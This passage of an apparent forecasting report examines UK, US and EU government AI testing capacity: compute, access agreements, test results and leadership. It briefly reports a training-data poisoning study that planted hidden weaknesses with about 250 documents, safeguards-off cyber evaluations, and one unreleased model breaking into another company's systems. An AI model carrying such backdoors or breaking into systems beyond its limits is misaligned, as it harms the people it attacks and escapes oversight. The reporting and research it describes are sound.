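Isambard-AI is a supercomputer at the University of Bristol and the main part of the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded machines for British researchers. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how quickly the team put it together. Bristol proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs in July 2023, and DSIT asked for the largest system the site's five megawatts of power would allow. The government announced the award on 13 September, and by mid-October Bristol had signed a contract with the manufacturer HPE for 5,448 GPUs. The hardware cost over £200 million, and running costs take the total above £300 million over five or six years.

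On 1 November, as the AI safety summit opened, the UK government promised the taskforce priority access to Isambard-AI and to Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with more than 1,000 Intel chips. The next day, the government made the same promise to the new institute in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which described the resource as a £300 million network that would raise Britain's AI computing capacity thirtyfold. At the time, the institute could not use either machine.

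| Date | Event | Isambard-AI chips installed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Government announces the award | 0 |
| November 2023 | Institute promised priority access | 0 |
| February 2024 | Institute reports that it has begun pre-deployment tests | 0 |
| March 2024 | First phase powers up, before opening to users | 168 |
| End of 2024 | Planned date for the full system | 168 planned to be in use since summer |
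| July 2025 | Full machine switches on | 5,448 |

The first phase had 168 chips, 3 per cent of the total. Bristol expected the first users in May or June 2024 and the full machine by the end of that year, but the full machine was about seven months late. It still took only 22 months from the announcement, and the team installed the first phase in a prefabricated data centre within about two weeks of its delivery. A conventional building would have taken much longer, so Isambard-AI is an unusually fast case. Dawn was also delayed. The government expected it to be running within two months of the summit, but in April 2024 McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors still expected it to enter full production later that year.

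Priority access did not guarantee the institute a set number of hours. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024), a set of slides for an April 2024 workshop, listed the institute among the bodies with a share of the machine. The grant terms on the slides made the funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) responsible for allocating time and let it decide who came first. If the institute has a fixed share, its size is not public.

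Competition for the rest of Isambard-AI's computing time is heavy. In its first year the machine served about 1,000 projects and 4,000 users, and every call for applications was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). The government has also promised time to companies. The university's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports awards of up to a million GPU hours for each start-up the fund backs. An award of a million hours is about 2 per cent of the 47.7 million GPU hours the machine would produce if every chip ran all year (5,448 × 8,760).

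Two of the ten projects that Bristol chose to illustrate the first year involve the institute. In one, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to measure how much malicious text an attacker would need to add to a model's training data to plant a hidden weakness. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) thanks the Isambard-AI team in its acknowledgements, which is the strongest public evidence that the institute used the machine. The researchers trained some of their models on a different academic computer, Baskerville.

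The second project tested whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave worse. Geodesic Research, a Cambridge research group, ran the study, and Bristol lists the institute as its partner. The group trained models on text that included invented documents about AI behaving well or badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding the documents about good behaviour cut how often models chose the misaligned option in simple test questions from 45 to 9 per cent. The paper credits both Cambridge Inference and the Bristol centre for computing power, so it is weaker evidence of the institute's own use.

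Bristol reports GPU hours for several other projects, including more than half a million for a group building language models for Welsh and other British languages, but not for these two projects. The second project's GPU hours can be estimated. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (fragment of text). The Geodesic models have 6.9 billion parameters and were each trained on about 500 billion tokens, so each needed about 2 × 10²² operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40 per cent of its rated speed, one model takes about 14,000 GPU hours. Four full training runs would take about 58,000 GPU hours, a little over 0.1 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

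An office could do research like this with a modest, dependable allocation. Neither project was a pre-release test of a frontier model, so they offer little evidence of whether the institute can run such tests quickly. In mid-2026, Bristol was still preparing a service for running models on behalf of many users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Until that service opens, a team that wants to test an open-weight model there has to set the model up itself.

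### The Edinburgh reversal

In October 2023 the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an exascale supercomputer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second. Officials expected to install the first phase in 2025, at a cost of about £800 million. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the project, along with £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, and said its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. By then the university had spent about £31 million on a building for the machine.

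The government reversed itself ten months later. The June 2025 Spending Review provided up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh and funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource.

A forecaster who relied on the first announcement would have expected scientists to be using an exascale machine in 2025 or 2026, but in June 2025 the project had only just recovered its funding. If the machine takes 22 months from then, as Isambard-AI did, it will open in April 2027, and it could take longer, because Isambard-AI was unusually fast. Within the same two years, a forecaster who took the August 2024 cancellation as final would have expected too little, since the new sum is within £50 million of the old one.

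The same government announced Isambard-AI in the same autumn, and that project survived the election. By then Bristol had a signed contract with HPE and 168 chips in place, whereas Edinburgh had a building but no machine on order. Funding was another warning sign, because Bristol's award came from a compute fund that the government had already announced, while Labour justified cancelling the Edinburgh project by saying that nobody had set money aside for it.

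It would have been a bigger mistake to count the Edinburgh machine towards the institute's capacity at all, because the institute kept testing models throughout the ten months in which the project was cancelled. The institute still claims on its website to have priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power. That figure includes the exascale programme, and Edinburgh's £750 million would be about half of it. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350 million by 2030, so most of the £1.5 billion is for machines that were not in service when the institute did the work described above.

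### American and European arrangements

The US centre has no national supercomputer of its own. It evaluates models that developers keep private mainly on the developers' systems, and when it evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, it ran downloaded copies on cloud servers. The modernisation loan is its closest equivalent to an equipment budget, and the $4.3 million that NIST recorded as a transfer in 2025 may be the first instalment. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and an agreement with AI companies about using them. Transformer reported that some House members had considered moving the centre to that department, among others. Moving to the Department of Energy could change the centre's access to computers more than any loan.

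The EU AI Office plans to rely on contractors and on access to developers' own machines under its draft evaluation rules. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can bring their own equipment, so the office does not have to buy GPUs that would soon be out of date. The Commission cannot easily outsource its secure test environments, because developers will want to know where their models are going.

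When the institute tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to watch the tests, limit how many run at once, or withdraw access. A large public machine such as Isambard-AI solves these problems only for open-weight models and models the institute trains itself. The institute can't run a private model there without a copy of the model's parameters, however many chips are available.

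### How far ahead compute speaks

The institute reported pre-deployment testing in February 2024, 17 months before the full Isambard-AI switched on. Its first paper crediting the machine came out in October 2025, 25 months after the government announced the award. The national computers therefore followed the institute's capacity to test frontier models. They are more plausible as a predictor of its research capacity, since the poisoning study would have been hard to do without large machines.

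The sequence also suggests that causation ran partly the other way. Ministers had already decided to build a strong institute, and that decision brought the taskforce money, recruits and priority access to the machines. An announcement of computing power is some evidence of that political commitment, but the budget is more direct evidence and is available a year or two before the machines are of any use.

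For a forecast of one to three years, a signed contract with a supplier is much stronger evidence than an announcement. One contract led to a working machine after about 21 months, against a plan of 12, though a single case is weak evidence. Once a machine is running, the most useful figure is the number of GPU hours that the testing team received and used in the past year. Acknowledgements in published papers are a partial substitute, although they appear months after the work and leave out anything confidential. In 2027, the opening of Bristol's service for running models will also be worth watching, because it would let the institute test new open-weight models there without first building the system to run them.

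## Access agreements and what they produced

Government offices can rent chips, but only a developer can give them access to a model it has not yet released. The EU AI Office has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026. The British and American offices rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and forecasters often treat a new agreement as a sign that tests will follow.

### The summit promise

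In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. When the AI safety summit closed on 2 November, Sunak announced what a UK government press release called a "ground-breaking plan" for governments and companies to work together to test new models before release.

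The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. Ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, "recognised the importance" of working with governments on tests of the next generation of models. In the text, no company promised to hand over a model, and no notice period was set. Governments also accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested models developed in their own countries. Eight of the ten companies were American, so on a literal reading most of this work fell to the US government.

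British officials soon described the deal more firmly. In a ministerial statement of 9 November (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023), the government welcomed companies' commitments to allow pre-deployment testing. By February 2024 a spokesperson called such testing "one of the key agreements companies signed up to", according to China Daily. The companies may have given private assurances that went beyond the text. But a forecaster who relied on the text alone would have correctly expected little from most of them in the first few months.

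The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that companies wanted the institute to explain what its tests involved, how long they took and what would happen if it found a risk. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to government testing and that the institute was "putting that into practice". But according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Politico reported that spring that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The institute's claim in February that it had begun such tests could still be true, because it could have begun with a single company.

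Access widened later in the year. By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). That total does not separate tests before release from tests after it.

Companies that cooperated early did not always continue to do so. Time reported in August 2025 that Google DeepMind, the most willing company in 2024, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without giving the institute access beforehand. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its pledges. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they asked it to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that tested each model, with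 dates.

The definition of deployment matters because a company that labels a public release "experimental" can argue that it has not yet deployed the model. OpenAI declined that year to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The summit text did not define deployment or frontier model.

### The American agreements

The US centre's agreements produced a public result sooner. On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the centre access to their major new models before and after release. The centre planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. On 19 November, 82 days later, the two bodies published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. The testers had access before the models were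 released, but the reports came out 28 and 13 days after release, respectively.

The British institute had been testing models for most of a year by then, which probably helped. The companies were also dealing with their own government.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the same announcement, NIST said developers "frequently" gave the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

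Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, and the link led to an error page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reports that the White House had told the centre to take the announcement down while it completed an executive order. The deletion is good evidence of who controlled the centre's announcements, but weak evidence about the agreements.

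Under the order President Trump signed on 2 June, the NSA's director decides when to share the classified benchmarks' results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

The public terms of the five arrangements are thin.

| Arrangement | Models covered | Time before release | Depth of access | Publication of results |
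|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2023 | Those of three companies | "Early or priority" | Not public | Not public |
| Summit, November 2023 | The "next generation" | Before and after release, no period given | Not stated | Governments to share results where safe |
| US, August 2024 | Major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Before and after release, no period given | Not public | Not public |
| US, May 2026 | Frontier models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Before and after release, no period given | Often without safeguards; classified settings allowed | Not public |
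| US order, June 2026 | "Covered frontier models", criteria not public | Up to 30 days before other partners | Not public | NSA director decides |

None of the public terms explain how either side can withdraw. All five arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can presumably stop cooperating at any time.

The signed agreements may be more precise than the announcements, but under the public terms an office has pre-deployment access whether it receives a model two days or two months before release. Only the June order specifies a number of days, and that number is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

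The administration met its August deadline for a detailed framework under the order but did not publish it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* reported that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or which "trusted partners" see models early. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

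### What the testers found

According to NIST, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. This total isn't comparable to the UK institute's count of 16 models, because an office can evaluate one model several times and the American count appears to include tests after release.

Few of the 40 evaluations are public. The centre had published the two joint tests of 2024 and several reports on Chinese models, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and two reports on DeepSeek's models. If those five were the only ones, seven in eight evaluations were already private before the White House stepped in. A forecaster who measured the centre's work by its published reports would have missed most of it.

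The UK institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what access can produce. The institute gave the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, "capture the flag" tasks, in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

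Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also has no defenders, so the result does not carry over directly to a well-protected company.

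In July the British and American offices ran the same simulation on Kimi K3, another Moonshot AI model, and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished once. By then the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two of them had finished six and seven of their ten attempts, respectively. Published results like these let outsiders follow how fast models are improving.

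The two offices could test the American models more thoroughly than Kimi K3. They ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which usually requires the developer's help. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the offices to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. That estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

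System cards, in which developers report a model's abilities and risks, are another measure. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre.

The UK institute has more than three times the centre's staff, so it should find more. If staff at both were equally productive, about one finding in four would come from the centre. The chance that none came from the centre would then be 32 per cent for four findings and 10 per cent for eight. Transformer does not give the number of findings, so the gap may reflect little more than staff size. Developers also choose which findings to list, and the centre may have classified results that no company can publish.

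In September 2025 OpenAI credited the centre with finding two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and said it had fixed them within one business day. That makes the centre's absence from the 2026 cards more noticeable, though two cards are a small sample.

### The publication halt

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times reported that the centre was still evaluating models internally, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer that testing and research continued as before. The halt therefore kept outsiders from seeing the centre's findings but did not, as far as anyone has reported, reduce its access to models.

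The centre still published some reports. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which it had finished on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, a week after that model's release and four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish its parameters. Both models came from Chinese companies that had no known agreement with the centre. The order to stop may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have made exceptions.

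Under the administration's AI plan, the centre was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". According to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the centre had reportedly stopped publishing on that subject. The main findings listed for GLM-5.2 cover general ability, cyberattacks, biology and resistance to manipulation, but not propaganda or censorship.

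The AP reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad for the summer but closer to the truth for the autumn, if "research" means the centre's own test results. The centre could still publish methods, and a partner could publish results. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often answered questions even after recognising that the information could be used for harm. On 24 November the centre itself published a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. It invited comments on the guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),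 until 22 February.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt on 30 June, before the August date the AP gave for Congress's questions. He accepted that the NSA had a role in testing but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that published findings help other researchers.

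Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, requesting answers by 1 September. He asked for the specific reasons for blocking the reports and removing the page about the testing agreements, and asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. In November the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### The Mythos and Fable decision

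In summer 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, according to Transformer, which does not specify which one. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, reportedly also received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities.

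The Commerce Department formally imposed the restrictions, but according to Transformer the decision came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, and Fall was not among them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer describes the centre's part in the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as similarly peripheral.

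This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and a test can influence a decision even when the testers don't take part in making it. Fall's technical meetings may have made it easier to restore access. But nobody who made the decision has publicly credited a finding by the centre, so the restrictions do not count as a decision that the centre changed. The centre had access to the model and the skill to test it, but others decided what happened, so a forecaster who took its access as a sign of influence would have been wrong.

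Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August to explain its policy on restricting models. They called the process "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) also criticizes the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque.

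### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. The UK institute had tested its first 16 models long before the EU AI Office could demand access to one. Governments can also rewrite agreements quickly as models change, as the US centre did with its OpenAI and Anthropic agreements.

Access agreements also rest on trust, which can give testers deeper access than a legal demand might. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards risks a leak that would put a dangerous tool into circulation. Budd described the centre as a trusted resource for leading American developers. OpenAI discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times. Government testers can bring classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that companies do not have, and each side has more reason to share its secrets if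 it trusts the other to keep them.

The weakness of voluntary agreements is that they reveal only what developers allow. Google DeepMind could leave the institute out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro release without breaking any law. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that by September 2025 companies were moving away from their public safety pledges while building closer relationships with testing bodies. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the British government had delayed a planned bill to make the testing agreements binding, and that the chair of the Commons technology committee feared ministers were trying to align with the Trump administration.

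Agreements built around a release date also miss models that companies use only internally. In August 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sent Bessent questions about federal oversight of such models after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). The US centre had tested some unreleased models by then, but voluntary agreements let developers choose which ones the centre sees.

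Secrecy makes these gaps harder to judge. Even if a developer and a government office trust each other, the public cannot check whether a model passed because it was safe, because the evaluators missed something or because the company had friends in government. Homeland Security News Wire published this argument against the White House framework, and it applies equally to the centre's unpublished evaluations. The writer accepted that details useful to attackers should stay classified but saw no reason to hide the criteria.

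The Mythos and Fable restrictions may change what developers are willing to share. In 2024, a company that let the US centre test its model risked little more than an unflattering report. Since summer 2026, it has also had reason to fear government restrictions on the model. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the June order could affect companies' release plans if they expect security officials to judge a model risky and delay it. If companies respond by sharing models later or with more safeguards in place, testers will lose access just as their findings begin to matter.

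Developers could also have incentives to accept government tests. A test gives a developer some protection if something goes wrong later, and refusing one makes compulsory reviews more likely. OpenAI's support for the centre is consistent with that. The 2027 system cards should help show which way the incentives work if they state how many days government testers had, whether safeguards were off and what the testers found. If a card from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI credits the US centre with a test before release, it would be the first public evidence that the May 2026 agreements had produced one.

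## Who is put in charge

Forecasters watch appointments partly because of cases like that of Chris Fall, the US centre's director in early summer 2026. He held technical meetings about Anthropic's restricted models while people closer to the president decided what would happen to the models. A leader can bring technical skill, standing with ministers or contacts in the companies, and an office without a leader may lack all of these. Appointments are also easy to track, because governments usually announce them with a name and a date, and anyone can count the days a post is vacant.

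### The US centre's directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, was a lawyer who had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House and on his executive order on AI. She left in early February 2025, about a year after her appointment and two weeks after Trump revoked the order, and later joined Anthropic. The administration was about to dismiss probationary staff, so her exit looked like the start of the centre's closure.

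The next appointment to attract much notice came in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned on about 20 July after roughly three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still doing both jobs on 8 November, 111 days later.

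| Period | Head of the centre | What the centre did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Kelly | First access agreements; two joint tests with the UK institute |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Between Kelly and Burns | Reports on DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models; found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent |
| April 2026 | Burns, for four days | Too short to judge |
| April to July 2026 | Fall | Agreements with three more developers; publication halt from June |
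| Since July 2026 | Raman, acting | Joint report on Kimi K3; a chemistry benchmark; draft guidance |

The centre's output doesn't track changes in its leadership. It announced the three new agreements on 5 May, weeks after Burns's removal, so Fall probably didn't have time to negotiate them from the beginning. The centre's visible work dropped most sharply when White House officials ordered it to stop publishing, while a permanent director was in post. The Kimi K3 report appeared three days after the news of Fall's resignation.

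Burns's appointment would have suggested that the centre was getting stronger, and his removal that it was getting weaker, but neither had much visible effect on the testing, probably because the people who run the tests stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, joined as head of AI safety in April 2024 and still held the post in July 2026. During that time the presidency changed hands and three directors left.

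An empty director's post can still harm the centre, though the harm may take longer to show. A permanent director argues for the centre's budget and staff positions and tries to get its findings to decision-makers. Raman has to do this for all of NIST, in a year when the White House wants to cut most of it. The centre has also lost staff, according to ABC News, and a stand-in may find it harder to recruit good replacements.

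### Closer to the White House

The centre's reporting line began to change around April 2026, the month the White House removed Burns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with him, according to a report by The Information that CNA carried in October. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

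In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan or an extension of it.

Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's work and alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in institutions this powerful. Others thought that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

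So far, more evidence supports the critics. Cairncross was already co-managing the centre in June, when he and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. There is less evidence that the centre has gained prominence, since it had only a marginal part in the Mythos and Fable decision some months after the joint management began. The White House asked Congress for a larger budget for the centre well before the October plan, so the move cannot explain that request. But the official's complaint about coordination suggests that the October plan was meant to fix this lack of influence, and the plan is too recent to judge.

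The critics and the optimists could both be right. An office whose staff sit near decision-makers can have more influence on decisions but produce less reliable findings, because the decision-makers would rather not hear some of them. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening while the centre's reports on American models stay private. A published finding that embarrassed a large American developer would be good evidence against the critics, and so would an official citing the centre's tests to explain a decision.

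Cairncross lost his job as national cyber director on 19 November. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, cites an unnamed person familiar with the change, who said Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Senators had raised the same doubt before confirming him. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will do the job until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the intended successor.

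One of the centre's two White House managers left after about seven months, and neither story reports who takes over his role there. The arrangement was based on an invitation to two named people, whereas a reporting line set by statute would have passed automatically to the next holder of the post.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. The group had formally adopted its charter by 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, Hindustan Times reported, and former AI adviser David Sacks and former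 secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The four leaders bring standing with the president and experience of business and law. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton has an engineering degree but became a lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ferguson was Virginia's solicitor general, Michael was chief business officer at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of them has been an AI researcher, but technical background matters less here because the group's job is to coordinate departments and give advice. A vice president is more useful for that than a scientist.

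The group has 120 days to report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its report is due around 12 February 2027, counting from 15 October. The report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of overregulation. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Of these subjects, compulsory notification matters most for oversight capacity, because the US centre cannot compel anything.

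When the Force's charter appeared, Democrat Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI illustrates Trahan's point. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, written shortly after the announcement, found nothing giving the group a role in enforcing the safety accord that six companies had signed in September. Clayton prefers risk-management methods that regulators and industry work out together, as in finance, and opposes a pause in development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

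The group was to submit its report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but by late November Stephen Miller had her job. Clayton now runs the intelligence agencies, the Force and, for the time being, the cyber director's office. He therefore oversees the NSA, which runs the classified tests of advanced models. A White House official said Clayton has worked closely with the NSA, the Treasury and the Pentagon's research staff, but didn't mention the Commerce Department or NIST. That would fit a shift of testing towards the intelligence agencies, but it's weak evidence, since the official was describing Clayton's work on cybersecurity as much as on AI.

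Kupor may matter more to the centre than the others because his agency can approve faster hiring and special pay rates for hard-to-fill posts without a new law. A recommendation in the February report to use these powers would help the centre more than another statement about how important it is.

### Eighteen months without a head in Brussels

The EU AI Office started with two senior posts empty, both directly relevant to frontier models. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported on 17 June 2024 that the Commission had yet to name a head of the AI Safety unit or a chief scientific adviser and wasn't expected to announce them until the summer. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had already relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, would lead the unit, but he never took the post.

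The Commission did not appoint a head of the unit until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*), 18 months after the office started in June 2024. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the office, ran the unit in the meantime.

Before the office opened, Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported fears that the lack of a leader would delay the Act. Some months later, when the adviser's post was also empty, Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office would struggle to recruit technical staff without a well-qualified scientific leader. They thought good scientists choose employers partly by who leads them, and pointed to the UK institute, which in under three months had hired staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at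 leading AI companies.

The prediction was partly wrong. Even without a permanent head or an adviser, the unit recruited the researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, according to Transformer. Hiring was slow, but low pay, nationality rules and long procedures would have caused much of the delay under any leader.

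The vacancy is also a poor explanation for the office's missed deadlines. The code of practice for general-purpose models came out ten weeks late, while the safety unit had no head. But the Commission also missed its deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems, even though the office's regulatory unit had a head, Kilian Gross, from the beginning.

Matthieu Delescluse, who was chosen to lead the unit, would have scored poorly on technical background. He had spent two decades on EU digital policy, including mobile roaming prices and the distribution of research funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal, citing Politico. In early 2026 he said at an event in London that the unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models and could use its formal powers if necessary.

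By early December the unit had publicly used only its power to request information, but it had begun using that power within weeks of gaining it, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely. Its questions were technical enough to suggest that specialists wrote them.

Delescluse probably deserves only some of the credit, because the law fixed the starting date and many of the specialists arrived before him. But a formal request is an administrative act, and someone who knows how the Commission approves documents may issue one faster than a newcomer from a laboratory. His lack of technical experience will matter more when the unit has to test a model and defend its findings against the developer's engineers.

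Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving mathematically that complex systems behave as intended, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser around the start of enforcement, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Euronews (2025) described the post as focusing particularly on testing models with the safety unit. Recruitment was still under way in May 2025, when work on the code of practice was busiest.

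### How Britain divided the job

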